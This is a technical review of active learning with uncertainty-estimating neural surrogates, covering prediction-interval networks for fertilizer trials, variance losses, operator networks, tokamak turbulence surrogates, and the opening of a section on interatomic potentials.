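Here ξ is the first network's largest error in the batch, d_U is the average distance from the measured values up to the upper bounds, and d_L is the average distance down to the lower bounds. The total loss is the width term plus λ times the coverage term.

Some earlier losses averaged the width only over intervals that contained their target. If the measured value is 24 and the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.2, such a loss would be zero because the interval misses the target, and training could get stuck. The width term in DualAQD adds the distances from the measured value to the two bounds, which gives 23.8 + 23.9 = 47.7, so training moves the bounds.

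If every measured value in the batch lies inside its interval, the width term equals d_U + d_L, and the total loss is smallest when both distances equal ξ + ln λ. With λ = 1, the average distance from the data to each bound equals the largest error, ξ. After each pass through the training set, the program changes λ by 0.1 × (0.95 − coverage). When the intervals contain all the data, λ falls by 0.005 per pass and the intervals narrow until about 5% of the values lie outside. The program also groups examples with similar interval widths into the same batch, so that one noisy example does not widen the intervals of less noisy ones.

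The width therefore comes from the first network's errors on its training data, so Morales and Sheppard treat the trained intervals as covering only the noise in the data. In the earlier paper, they added an estimate of model uncertainty using Monte Carlo dropout, running the network 100 times with some units randomly switched off. They also warn that there is no guarantee the intervals hold for inputs unlike the training data. On one real wheat field, the intervals were wider in an area that had received a nitrogen rate absent from the training years. But fewer than 95% of that field's yields fell inside the intervals, so some were still too narrow.

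ASPINN handles unfamiliar inputs with a different method, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *PI3NN*. The interval network's output biases, the constants added to its outputs, start at a large value, so the intervals start wide. Training is meant to narrow them where there are data and leave them wide elsewhere, but the loss does not enforce this. All inputs share the output biases, so training can lower them and narrow the intervals everywhere. The intervals stay wide outside the data only if the network narrows them through features specific to the training inputs.

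### From interval width to reducible uncertainty

A wide interval may reflect noise or a lack of data. ASPINN separates the two with a quantity Q, which Morales and Sheppard call potential epistemic uncertainty. For a candidate input, ASPINN finds all measurements within a distance θ whose values lie inside their own intervals. Q is the smallest gap between any of these values and its upper bound, plus the smallest gap between any of them and its lower bound. If there are no measurements within θ, Q is the full width of the interval.

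For example, if the interval runs from 40 to 50 everywhere in the neighbourhood and the only measurement is 44, the gaps are 6 and 4, so Q is 10, the full width. If later measurements range from 40.5 to 49.6, the smallest gaps are 0.4 and 0.5, and Q falls to 0.9. The interval is as wide as before, but the measurements now span nearly all of it, so the width must come mainly from noise.

Q is a heuristic, and Morales and Sheppard do not present it as an estimate of the epistemic variance. Q is also undefined for an input when all the nearby measurements lie outside their predicted intervals, even though the interval network is clearly wrong there and a new measurement would be useful.

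### The sampling rule

Ideally, the program would test each candidate by adding a guessed measurement there, retraining both networks and recomputing Q everywhere. This is too slow, so ASPINN uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that here gives each input x the variance Q(x) and gives two inputs a distance D apart the correlation exp(−D²/2r²). A measurement reduces the variance to zero at its own location and partly reduces it nearby. The program picks the candidate that reduces the total variance most.

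The rule simplifies. A measurement at a candidate p lowers the variance at x by Q(x) times the squared correlation, so the total reduction is:

reduction(p) = Σₓ Q(x) · exp(−D(x, p)²/r²)

The first choice is therefore the peak of a smoothed map of Q. With r = 0.15, the value used in the tests, and inputs spaced 0.1 apart, an isolated input with Q = 10 scores 10, while an input in the middle of a broad region with Q = 6 scores about 16, so the program samples the broad region first. To choose several inputs at once, it updates the variances after each choice, so the next choice falls elsewhere. The program has to score every possible input, which becomes impractical with many input variables.

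### Tests on known functions and a simulated wheat field

Morales and Sheppard first tested ASPINN on three functions of one variable with known noise, leaving deliberate gaps in the starting data. For the function 10 + 5cos(x²/5), more than 1,000 points covered most of the range from −10 to 10, but only one fell between −8 and −5, where the function goes through a whole oscillation. Very few fell between 6 and 7, a much shorter stretch. A method based only on data density could not identify which gap mattered more.

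The fourth problem is a simulated wheat site, with a yield formula based on a real field:

yield = P/15 + (A/π + 1) · tanh(0.1N / (3V + 2)) + noise

P is the year's rainfall, A is the direction the slope faces, V is a radar measurement related to soil moisture, and N is the nitrogen rate, which is the only input the farmer controls. Each round simulates one season with random rainfall, and the program chooses one of six rates from 0 to 150 pounds per acre. A simulation was necessary because competing methods could not be compared on a real site, which can receive only one rate per season.

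The competing methods were Monte Carlo dropout, a plain Gaussian process, and an ensemble of five normalizing flows (networks that output a whole probability distribution). Each method ran ten times, for 50 rounds per run. After each round, a new DualAQD network learned intervals from the data the method had collected. The score was the average distance between the intervals' upper bounds and the ideal 95% upper bounds, plus the same average for the lower bounds. The table gives the area under the curve of this score over the rounds, where lower is better.

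| Problem | Monte Carlo dropout | Gaussian process | Flow ensemble | ASPINN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 + 5cos(x + 2) | 112.6 | 123.9 | 113.4 | 97.3 |
| 7 sin(x) | 113.8 | 110.2 | 106.4 | 86.0 |
| 10 + 5cos(x²/5) | 30.4 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 17.1 |
| Simulated wheat site | 614.7 | 593.5 | 730.8 | 496.9 |

ASPINN beat the best competitor by 14–26%. All twelve pairwise comparisons were significant at the 0.05 level, although three had p-values of about 0.04, which is weak evidence given twelve tests. Monte Carlo dropout tended to sample some regions too often and neglect others.

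The comparison included no method that chose inputs at random or spaced them evenly, so it ranks four ways of measuring uncertainty but does not show that any of them beats a simple design. The score also uses the same kind of interval network that ASPINN uses to choose its samples, which may favour ASPINN.

The wheat result is also hard to interpret. Nitrogen changes the simulated yield by at most 1.5 units. The main text gives the noise a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2 units, so it can exceed the fertilizer's whole effect, but the appendix gives noise ten times smaller. If the area counts each of the 50 seasons as one unit, ASPINN's area of 497 means that the two bounds were off by a total of about 10 units in an average season, far more than nitrogen's effect. Running 50 seasons would also take a century on a field used for a trial every other year.

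### The mean-and-variance approach

An older approach assumes that the outputs scatter around their mean in a normal distribution. The surrogate then returns a mean μ and a variance σ², and training minimises the Gaussian loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the measured value, without its constant:

loss = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

The second term penalises a variance that is too small for the error, and the first penalises one that is too large. For a single point with error r = y − μ, the derivative of the loss with respect to σ² is:

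1/(2σ²) − r²/(2σ⁴)

This derivative is negative when σ² is below r² and positive when σ² is above it, so the loss is smallest when σ² equals the squared error, r². If the error is 0.1, for example, the loss is −1.80 at σ² = 0.01, −1.48 at σ² = 0.04 and −1.00 at σ² = 0.0025.

When the data are noisy, points with similar inputs have different errors, and the best variance for them is the average of their squared errors, which is a reasonable estimate of the aleatoric uncertainty. Data from a noise-free simulator have no scatter, so the errors in the loss are only the network's misfit on its training data, and the variance output learns the size of that misfit.

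The misfit r can also go to zero when a network is flexible enough to fit every training point, as Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) describe in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*. As it does, only the first term of the derivative remains, and it pushes σ² toward zero ever faster. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023) similarly notes that, unless training restrains them, such networks fit at least one point to arbitrary precision, and the loss has no lower limit there.

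Jordahn and colleagues use held-out data, as DEUP does. They train a network to predict the mean, freeze it, and then use the held-out data to fit the variance with a linear layer that reads the frozen network's internal features. They tested this method on properties of small molecules. For the energy at absolute zero, its Gaussian loss on test data was −3.46, against −2.98 for the best network that learned mean and variance together (lower is better). For polarizability, the jointly trained networks did better. They also found that many existing methods worked well after their variances were rescaled using held-out data.

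Training the mean and variance together can also make the predicted mean less accurate. The loss divides each point's squared error by σ², so a point with a large predicted variance has little influence on the mean, and the network may never learn to fit it. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, reduce this effect by multiplying each point's loss by a power of its predicted variance.

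Patel and Waslander (2022), in *Accurate Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation using Decoupled Prediction Interval Networks*, avoid the conflict by training the prediction first and the interval second, as ASPINN later did. They also used the intervals for active learning on nine standard data sets and had the lowest error on eight. Much of the advantage came from better predictions, though. On a data set on building energy use, their error was already up to 54% lower than that of competing methods in the first round, and up to 73% lower by the tenth.

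### Variance where there are no data

The Gaussian loss is a sum over training points, so it does not make the predicted variance grow away from them. There, the variance output has to extrapolate, as an error network does. *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg, 2019) showed this with noisy data from x sin(x) between 0 and 10. The predicted mean fitted the data almost perfectly, but the predicted variance was too small inside the range and did not grow outside it, where the mean was wrong.

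They made it grow by changing the network's formula. If v(x) is the learned variance and δ is the distance from x to the nearest of a set of points that represent the training data, the reported variance is:

σ²(x) = (1 − ν(δ)) · v(x) + ν(δ) · η

The weight ν rises from about 0 near the data to 1 far away, so the variance moves toward η, a value fixed in advance. *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (2022) describes training the variance on artificial inputs outside the data instead. Both methods widen the error bar far from the data, but neither measures the error there. A surrogate with η set too low will still be overconfident.

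The score used to choose new data can instead include the distance to the nearest training input directly. *A Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Neural Operator for Mechanics of Spinodal Metamaterial* (2026) describes a surrogate that predicts the stress in an artificial material with a designed internal structure. Its sampling program rescales the predicted variance and this distance so that each ranges from 0 to 1, adds them, and simulates the candidates with the highest totals.

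### Operator networks with a variance output

In *Active operator learning with predictive uncertainty quantification for partial differential equations*, Winovich, Daneker and colleagues (2025) applied the Gaussian loss to operator networks. These surrogates take a whole function as input, such as a map of heat sources, and return the solution of a differential equation as another function. The two common designs required different ways of adding a variance.

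A deep operator network, or DeepONet, has two parts. The branch network takes the input function and returns coefficients, and the trunk network takes a location and returns the values of learned basis functions there. The prediction is the sum of the coefficients multiplied by the corresponding basis values. Winovich and colleagues split the last two layers of both parts so that the same network also produces a second set of coefficients and basis values. Their products sum to log σ, where σ is the uncertainty of the prediction.

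Winovich and colleagues found it hard to build a variance output into a Fourier neural operator (FNO), which processes its input as a sum of waves on a fixed grid. They got the best results from a second network that reads the same input, returns one log σ for each time step, and trains jointly with the FNO through the Gaussian loss.

The uncertainty that Winovich and colleagues' networks predict is the size of the misfit that remains late in training. They describe it as mainly aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise in the data, but their training data were noise-free solutions. For a DeepONet solving the Poisson equation, which describes steady heat flow among other things, the predicted standard deviations matched the spread of the errors late in training with an R² of 0.977 (1 is perfect).

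They also tested the uncertainty outside the training range. For a nonlinear diffusion–reaction equation, the training solutions varied over length scales from 0.20 to 0.30. At a length scale of 0.13, where solutions are much more wrinkled, the error was 17%, against 1–3% in the training range, and the predicted uncertainty rose as well. At 0.37, where solutions are smoother, the error was only 1% and the uncertainty correctly stayed low. This is consistent with the argument about the loss, because the error had already tripled within the training range as the length scale fell from 0.30 to 0.20, and the variance output could continue that trend. There was no such trend to continue in a separate search for the best setting of a small system, where the variance output underestimated the error in part of the input range.

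The active-learning experiment used an equation for a substance that drifts and spreads in a flow. The networks started with 250 solved cases from a pool of 5,000 and received 50 more in each of ten rounds, for a total of 750. Networks with an uncertainty estimate received the cases where that estimate was highest, and the plain FNO received random ones. The errors below are averages over ten runs.

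| Network | Error with 750 cases | Errors within 3 predicted standard deviations | Training time, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FNO, random choice | 9.0% | – | 9 min |
| FNO with variance network | 8.3% | 95.6% | 10 min |
| Ensemble of 15 FNOs | 7.6% | 99.1% | 132 min |
| FNO with Monte Carlo dropout | 9.2% | 90.3% | 21 min |

The variance network reduced the error by 7.5% and added almost no training time. Its error bars were too wide for typical errors and too narrow for rare large ones. About 4.4% of errors exceeded three standard deviations, compared with 0.3% for a normal distribution. The ensemble was better calibrated and reduced the error by 15%, but it took two more hours to train. Adding 150 randomly chosen cases to the first 600 reduced the plain FNO's error by as much, and solving them took only 23 minutes. For a solver this fast, a larger random sample is probably a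 better use of the time than an ensemble.

The improvement may not come entirely from choosing better cases. The plain FNO differed from the others in both its training and how its data was chosen, and Winovich and colleagues did not test the variance network with randomly chosen cases. They also measured the error on the whole pool, including the training cases, so moving the hardest cases into the training set lowers the measured error even if the network is no better on new cases.

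The second problem was a wave equation on a star-shaped region, with a pool of 20,000 cases. The variance output improved the DeepONet by about 20% throughout. It made the FNO worse at first and helped only after about 500 cases. At 300 cases, the FNO's median error was 16%, against 12% for random choice. The predicted uncertainties tracked the real errors much less closely than in the Poisson test, with an R² of 0.73 for the DeepONet and 0.29 for the FNO. The choice of network mattered more than how the data were chosen. With 750 cases, the plain FNO had a median error of 2.6%, against 5.5% for the DeepONet used to choose its own data.

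Winovich and colleagues concede that the advantages of active learning were "not as clear-cut as one may have hoped for". In the wave problem, solving the 750 cases took about two hours, but retraining the FNO and its variance network in every round took 28 hours. Solving all 20,000 cases took 55.5 hours, and a plain FNO trained once on all of them reached an error of 1.35%. A wheat trial suits the method better, because a day of retraining is short compared with a growing season.

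## Fusion plasma turbulence: choosing new simulations by uncertainty

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped device that holds hot plasma, a gas of charged particles, in a magnetic field so that atomic nuclei can fuse. Turbulence carries heat and particles out of the plasma, which limits how hot the core can become. A model of the whole device has to recalculate this transport at many radii and time steps, so physicists want a fast surrogate for the calculation.

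The most detailed reference methods are very slow. In *Linear-Stability-Guided Two-Stage Surrogate Model for Nonlinear ITG-TEM Turbulence* (Cho, Wan and colleagues, 2026), one full simulation with the GENE code takes about four hours on two high-end graphics processors (GPUs). A simpler code, QuaLiKiz, calculates how fast small disturbances grow and estimates the transport from that, which takes a little over half a minute on one processor core. Two studies of active learning, from 2024 and 2025, used QuaLiKiz as a test case for codes like GENE.

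### Many inputs and many zeros

QuaLiKiz surrogates take 15 or 16 inputs, including the steepness of the temperature and density profiles, the twist of the magnetic field and the amount of impurities. A grid with only three values for each of 16 inputs has 43 million points.

Simulations in much of this space add little information. Turbulence starts only where the profiles are steep enough. Below that threshold the plasma is stable, and the turbulent flux, the rate at which turbulence carries heat or particles outward, is exactly zero. *Efficient training sets for surrogate models of tokamak turbulence* (Zanisi, Ho and colleagues, 2024) studies ion-temperature-gradient (ITG) turbulence using a data set of QuaLiKiz runs based on 2,135 experiments at JET, a tokamak in England. ITG turbulence appeared for fewer than 25% of the inputs. Runs near the threshold help to locate it, but a run far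 below it shows only that the flux there is zero.

The zeros also make a surrogate's accuracy hard to judge. Zanisi and colleagues trained a single network on stable and turbulent states together. It scored well on a test set that was mostly zeros, but much worse on the turbulent states alone.

### ADEPT: skipping the stable states

Zanisi and colleagues therefore divided the work. In their method, ADEPT, a classifier predicts whether a plasma state is turbulent, and other networks, called regressors, predict five fluxes. Each of these models is an ensemble of five networks. ADEPT starts with 20,000 randomly chosen states and then repeats four steps:

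1. The classifier screens 300,000 random states from a pool of unlabelled ones and drops those it predicts to be stable.
2. For each remaining state, the program adds up the epistemic variances of the five predicted fluxes. The epistemic variance is the variance of the five networks' mean predictions.
3. The program labels the 1,024 states with the highest totals. This number doubles every 30 rounds.
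4. All the networks train again on the larger data set.

ADEPT chose up to 200,000 states in 36 hours. Random sampling needed between 2 and 20 times as much data to reach the same accuracy, depending on the output. Earlier networks had trained on about 20 million states, and ADEPT roughly matched or beat them on every flux with 1% of the data. An early conference abstract on this work, by Burr, Madula and colleagues (2022), *Active learning pipeline for surrogate models of gyrokinetic turbulence*, reported a 250-fold reduction in data, but the comparison with random sampling is more informative because the older networks differed in design as well as data.

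Zanisi and colleagues estimated that using the classifier to skip stable states reduced the data needed by a factor of 3 to 5, and that choosing by uncertainty contributed a factor of at most 5. They separated the two effects by comparing ADEPT with random sampling from turbulent states only, which is like giving random sampling a perfect classifier. ADEPT still did better for most fluxes, but it was slightly worse for the ion heat flux, the main output. When they trained ADEPT on the ion heat flux alone, it beat random sampling on that flux, but its classifier became worse than one trained on random data. The selection rule used only the regressors' uncertainty, so it took no account of which states would improve the classifier.

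Retraining took much less computation than it saved on generating data. Labelling 2 million random states would take about 20,000 processor-core hours, plus 8 GPU-hours of training. Labelling ADEPT's 200,000 states would take about 2,000 core-hours, plus 36 GPU-hours of training. These are estimates, because the labels already existed and Zanisi and colleagues ran no new simulations.

When ADEPT replaced QuaLiKiz in models of two JET experiments, the resulting temperature, density and rotation profiles changed by less than 10%. However, ADEPT's error bars were clearly too narrow for ion heat fluxes beyond the training data.

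### A classifier that measures distance

Ho, Zanisi and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient dataset construction using active learning and uncertainty-aware neural networks*, ran new QuaLiKiz simulations in each round of active learning. They also replaced the ensembles with single networks that estimate their own uncertainty. Ensembles can be overconfident in sparsely filled parts of the training range, and they require training and storing several networks for every output.

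Their classifier is a spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced this design, which makes two changes to an ordinary classifier.

The first change protects against feature collapse, which makes unfamiliar inputs look familiar. Spectral normalization limits the weights of each hidden layer so that the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most c. The standard design uses layers that add their result g(x) to their own input, so the output is h(x) = x + g(x). If c is below 1, the distance between two inputs then has a lower limit as well as an upper one:

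(1 − c) · |x − x′| ≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ (1 + c) · |x − x′|

With c = 0.5, for example, two inputs that are 10 units apart are still 5 to 15 units apart after one layer.

The second change replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, the kind of statistical model that ASPINN used to choose fertilizer rates. A layer with fixed random weights turns the features into a large set of waves, and the output is a weighted sum of them. This gives a mean, and a variance that grows with distance from the training inputs in feature space. The mean is a logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of turbulence, so 0 means 50% and 3 means about 95%.

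In the 2020 tests on photographs and on questions put to a conversational system, SNGP was about as good as an ensemble at calibration and at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and as fast as a single network. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that SNGP does not capture the differences between separately trained networks, which can reach quite different solutions.

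SNGP also gives only one uncertainty value, which can be large either because the state is near the boundary between stable and turbulent plasma or because it is far from all the training data.

### A Bayesian network for the flux

For each plasma state, the regressors return a predicted flux μ, a model uncertainty σ_m and a data uncertainty σ_d. Ho and colleagues call them Bayesian neural networks, following the paper that proposed the design. A fully Bayesian network has a probability distribution for every weight, but the weights here are single numbers and only the output layer returns distributions.

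The model uncertainty, σ_m, represents how much the prediction would vary if the network were retrained from different random starting values. To learn it without an ensemble, the training program adds random noise to real inputs, creating artificial inputs around and beyond the data, and trains σ_m toward a preset value at those inputs. Ho and colleagues had first tried an evidential network for regression, from the same family as the classifiers that Bengs and colleagues criticised, but its uncertainty did not identify gaps in the training data.

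The data uncertainty represents how much the output varies among nearby inputs. This variation comes from numerical errors, limited resolution and convergence criteria, which can make QuaLiKiz's output jump between neighbouring plasma states even though the code is deterministic.

Training often failed at first. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each predicted distribution and its target, which grows with the square of the distance between their means. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.001, the preset value in this study, and means 0.1 apart, the divergence is 0.1²/(2 × 0.001²) = 5,000. A single term this large can change the weights so much that training doesn't recover. Ho and colleagues switched to the Fisher–Rao distance, which grows roughly with the logarithm of the separation and is about 13 in the same case. Failures became much rarer but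 did not stop.

### Scoring the candidates

Ho and colleagues generated a pool of 500 million unlabelled plasma states and a starting set of 100 labelled ones. Each round dealt with turbulence driven by the ion temperature gradient (ITG), trapped electrons or the electron temperature gradient. The program trained the classifier and the regressors for that type, scored a random subset of the pool, ran QuaLiKiz on the best candidates and added the results to the training set. The next round moved on to the next type.

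The classifier's score is proportional to its uncertainty. The score for each flux is:

flux score = s · [(σ_m − ½σ_d) + 10⁴ · (σ_m − ½σ_d)/μ]

The constant s puts the different fluxes on a similar scale. The program sets the score to zero if the classifier predicts a stable plasma, or if the predicted flux exceeds 600, because QuaLiKiz results that large usually fail later checks.

The first term in the brackets is an absolute uncertainty and the second is a relative one. Fluxes span several orders of magnitude, so absolute uncertainty alone would favour states with the largest fluxes, but users of these surrogates often need the most accuracy near the threshold, where fluxes are small. Since μ is never above 600, the relative term is always at least 17 times the absolute one, so the rule effectively ranks states by relative uncertainty. For example, a state with a flux of 100, a model uncertainty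 of 10 and a data uncertainty of 4 has a relative uncertainty of (10 − 2)/100 = 0.08. A state with a flux of 2 and uncertainties of 0.8 and 0.2 has 0.7/2 = 0.35, so it ranks higher.

Subtracting half of σ_d steers the program away from states where the output merely scatters. When the reference method is deterministic, the subtraction may also steer the program away from real but very steep changes in the flux, which look like scatter among nearby inputs. More simulations there would resolve them.

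An ITG state has six scores, one from the classifier and five from the fluxes, and one score would dominate a simple sum. The program therefore draws many sets of random weights between 0 and 1, computes the weighted sum of the scores for each set, and picks the states with the highest sums. Each set of weights emphasises different outputs, so the chosen batch is useful for several.

After each batch, a filter removes QuaLiKiz results that are physically inconsistent, such as negative heat fluxes. The filter removes more turbulent states than stable ones, so the program drops some stable states to keep the two groups balanced. Each round was meant to add about 200 states, half of them turbulent.

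### Results after 45 rounds

The 45 rounds produced a training set of about 10,000 states. The table compares the result with ADEPT's. The F1 score combines the share of predicted turbulent states that are turbulent with the share of turbulent states that the classifier finds. A perfect score is 1.

| | ADEPT | Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 15 | 16 |
| Types of turbulence | 1 | 3 |
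| Labels | existing data set | new QuaLiKiz runs |
| Starting set | 20,000 | 100 |
| Final training set | 200,000 | about 10,000 |
| Accuracy of fluxes (R²) | 0.91–0.96 | about 0.75 |
| Accuracy of classifier (F1) | 0.95 | about 0.75–0.85 |

Ho and colleagues extrapolate that their method would approach ADEPT's accuracy with a data set of about the same size, despite the extra input. They have not tested this, and they note that the improvement per round shrank faster than expected. The networks are not yet accurate enough for use in plasma models and systematically underpredict large fluxes. Predictions of the momentum flux improved less than those of the other fluxes because the scoring neglected it in later rounds.

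A fairer test compares these networks with the same networks trained on equal numbers of random states from the pool. The actively chosen data gave clearly better regressors and better classifiers, but the classifiers hardly improved between the first round and the last. Ho and colleagues suspect that the SNGP's uncertainty was often high at the outer edge of the stable data, so the program explored that edge instead of the boundary where turbulence begins. The classifiers' lead over random sampling probably came from the balance between stable and turbulent states in their training data.

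To get a starting set of 100 states that passed the filter and had a balanced mix of all turbulence types, Ho and colleagues ran QuaLiKiz about 10,000 times, roughly as many runs as there are states in the final training set. Those runs take about 100 core-hours with QuaLiKiz, but would take 80,000 GPU-hours with GENE, at 8 GPU-hours per run. Retraining is a smaller concern for slow codes. In the last rounds, training six networks one after another would have taken 14 to 46 GPU-hours, about as much as two to six GENE simulations.

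The program is also limited to the states in its pool. In a separate test with ordinary ensembles, Ho and colleagues drew the pool from a bell-shaped distribution and tested the surrogate on inputs spread evenly over the same range. The regressors failed badly because the pool had too few states in the outer parts of the range. Ho and colleagues addressed this by making the pool as large as their computers' memory allowed and centring it on the conditions that users are most likely to meet.

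*TGLF-WINN* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with a surrogate for another fast turbulence code, which has 31 inputs. With a quarter of the data, choosing simulations by uncertainty instead of at random reduced the error from about 0.103 to 0.083. Drawing the candidates from realistic plasma conditions at each radius reduced it by 0.031, more than the selection rule did. According to the abstract, the final error is within 4.3% of that of the same network trained on all the data, but the errors in the results, 0.083 and 0.058, differ by more than 40%.

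### How much a measurement tells

Ho and colleagues chose the factor of one half in their discount by a rough calibration. Information theory offers a rule without such a factor. MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, proposed ranking candidate measurements by how much each should teach about the model. Ukil and Bernasconi (2012), in *Neural Network-Based Active Learning in Multivariate Calibration*, give the approximate formula:

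information gain = ½ log(1 + V/σ²)

V is the variance of the model's uncertainty, and σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The formula follows from the entropy of a normal distribution, which measures how uncertain a value is and equals half the logarithm of the variance plus a constant. Before the measurement, its result has variance V + σ². If the model were known exactly, the variance would be only σ². The information gain is the difference between the entropies for these two variances.

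If the noise is the same everywhere, the rule simply picks the largest V. If it varies, the choice can be quite different. Programs often rank candidates by their total variance, V + σ², although, as *Uncertainty Disentanglement with Non-stationary Heteroscedastic Gaussian Processes for Active Learning* (2022) notes, new data in a noisy place are unlikely to improve the model. Consider three candidates:

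| Candidate | Model uncertainty V | Noise σ² | Total | Information gain | σ_m − ½σ_d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.05 | −0.50 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| C | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 1.06 |

A has the highest total uncertainty, but nine tenths of its variance is noise. C has the highest information gain. If the predicted fluxes are equal, C also ranks first, narrowly, under the discount that Ho and colleagues use (last column).

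In a model with normal distributions, one measurement reduces the variance at its own location from V to Vσ²/(V + σ²). The variance falls from 4 to 2 at candidate B and from 2 to 0.4 at candidate C. Measuring at C gives the larger information gain because the variance there falls by 80%, compared with 50% at B. But B is the better choice for reducing the squared error at the chosen point, because its variance falls by 2, compared with 1.6 at C.

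The formula also fails for a deterministic code, because σ² = 0 gives every candidate an infinite gain. The program then has to rank candidates by V or assume a small amount of noise.

Tests on real data support removing the noise from the score. In *Decoupled PFNs* (2026), choosing by model uncertainty gave a lower error than choosing by total uncertainty in 7 of 10 comparisons. The advantage was smaller on smooth functions with little noise, where the two scores rank candidates in nearly the same order.

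All these rules assume that the model can represent the true function, which MacKay said may be their main weakness. For example, Ukil and Bernasconi point out that if the model is too simple, its uncertainty may lead the program to collect data in the wrong places.

Networks can also disagree in ways that variance-based uncertainty doesn't measure, as *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) explains. Suppose one network predicts a flux of either 0 or 10 with equal probability, and another predicts a bell curve with mean 5 and standard deviation 5. Their means and variances are identical, so the variance-based epistemic uncertainty is zero. This could easily happen near the turbulence threshold, where the flux may or may not be zero.

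### Screening runs of a slower code

Cho and colleagues applied the classifier idea to GENE. They first ran about 119,000 short simulations, each calculating only whether one disturbance grows and how fast. They trained a surrogate on the roughly 102,000 that passed their checks, and it identified the correct state (stable or one of two types of turbulence) in 97.6% of test cases. They then sampled inputs for full simulations and kept only those for which the surrogate predicted strong growth over a wide range of disturbances. This screening, which did not rank inputs by uncertainty, produced a database of 660 full simulations.

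The short simulations used for screening took about 20,000 GPU-hours, almost four times as much as the 660 full ones. The predicted growth rates also served as inputs to the surrogate for the full simulations. To test extrapolation, Cho and colleagues held out the 132 cases with the strongest growth. With the ordinary inputs alone, the average error in the integrated heat flux was 11.8% on familiar cases and 20.2% on the held-out ones. Adding the growth rates reduced these errors to 11.3% and 14.6%.

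Their screening also leaves out weakly turbulent plasma near the threshold, the region that Ho and colleagues' rule favours. If the cut-off were moved closer to the threshold, a classifier trained on growth alone would pass some states whose flux is close to zero. This is because, as Zanisi and colleagues point out, turbulent transport in full simulations begins at somewhat steeper profiles than those at which small disturbances start to grow.

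### A smooth function of four inputs

Particle physics provides a much easier case. When two heavy nuclei pass each other at nearly the speed of light without touching, the electric field of each acts on the other like a stream of photons. To interpret these near misses, physicists need the photon flux, which is the number of photons at each energy. The reference method is a two-dimensional integral over the nucleus. Simulation programs may take up to 15 minutes to tabulate the flux at the start of every job, and a large study runs thousands of jobs.

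Ragoni and Seger (2026), in *A fast Bayesian surrogate for the photon flux in ultra-peripheral collisions*, trained a network to predict the logarithm of the flux from four inputs: the photon energy, the distance between the nuclei, a shift in the nuclear radius and the blurriness of the nucleus's edge. The network estimates its uncertainty by Monte Carlo dropout. In each round, the network trains for 10 passes through the data. The program then generates new candidate inputs, mostly at energies where the previous round's uncertainty was high, and computes the flux integral for the candidates with the highest uncertainty. The loop stops when the largest relative uncertainty falls below 15%.

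The final training set had about 2,000 points, and training took about 30 minutes on one processor core. At the one distance shown, the surrogate's predictions were on average within 2% of the integral. Ragoni and Seger estimate that uniform sampling would have needed roughly a hundred times as many integrals, but they don't show a surrogate trained on uniformly sampled points for comparison.

Their 15% stopping rule is also hard to reconcile with the final uncertainty band, which is 22–23% wide over most of the range. They attribute the band to the measured uncertainty in the nucleus's size and edge. More integrals cannot reduce that uncertainty, so a loop that included it in its stopping rule might never stop.

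The photon-flux problem is favourable in several ways. It has only four inputs, so 2,000 points are equivalent to a grid with almost seven values per input. The turbulence problem has 16 inputs, so its 10,000 states are equivalent to fewer than two values per input, and even the pool of 500 million is equivalent to only about three and a half. Each photon-flux candidate therefore has training points fairly close by, and a modest number of candidates is enough to find where the network is most uncertain. The logarithm of the flux also changes smoothly, with no threshold and no region of exact zeros, so each new integral improves the predictions around it. Finally, the integral has no scatter that could be mistaken for a lack of data.

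Simpler methods also do well on easy problems. Ukil and Bernasconi cite tests in which placing each new point as far as possible from the existing ones clearly beat random sampling only when there were few inputs. For a smooth function of four inputs, that simple design is the main baseline for comparison, but Ragoni and Seger did not test it.

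## Atomic simulations: an extrapolation grade computed from the training set

The training data for the turbulence surrogates were selected from a pool assembled in advance. A surrogate for the forces between atoms instead generates its own inputs, because its predictions determine how the atoms move and therefore which arrangement it evaluates next.

Molecular dynamics simulates a material by computing the force on every atom, moving the atoms forward in time by about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ s), and repeating. The usual reference method for the forces is density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation of how the electrons are distributed. Its run time grows with the cube of the number of atoms, which in practice limits DFT simulations to hundreds of atoms and hundreds of picoseconds (1 ps = 10⁻¹² s).

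A machine-learned interatomic potential replaces DFT with a much faster formula. It computes the total energy as a sum of one contribution per atom, each depending only on that atom's neighbours within a few ångströms (1 Å is 10⁻¹⁰ m). The force on an atom is the negative gradient of the predicted energy with respect to the atom's position.

### How a simulation leaves its training data

A training set can rarely cover every atomic arrangement in advance. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) cites a training set for aluminium that took 6,300 DFT calculations on cells of more than 100 atoms, just to capture eight crystal structures. *In operando active learning of interatomic interaction during large-scale simulations* (Hodapp and Shapeev, 2020) reports that building such a set by hand takes months and sometimes years.

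Gaps in the training data are especially dangerous here because atoms move toward lower predicted energy. If the potential wrongly predicts a low energy for an arrangement missing from that data, the forces push the atoms toward that arrangement.

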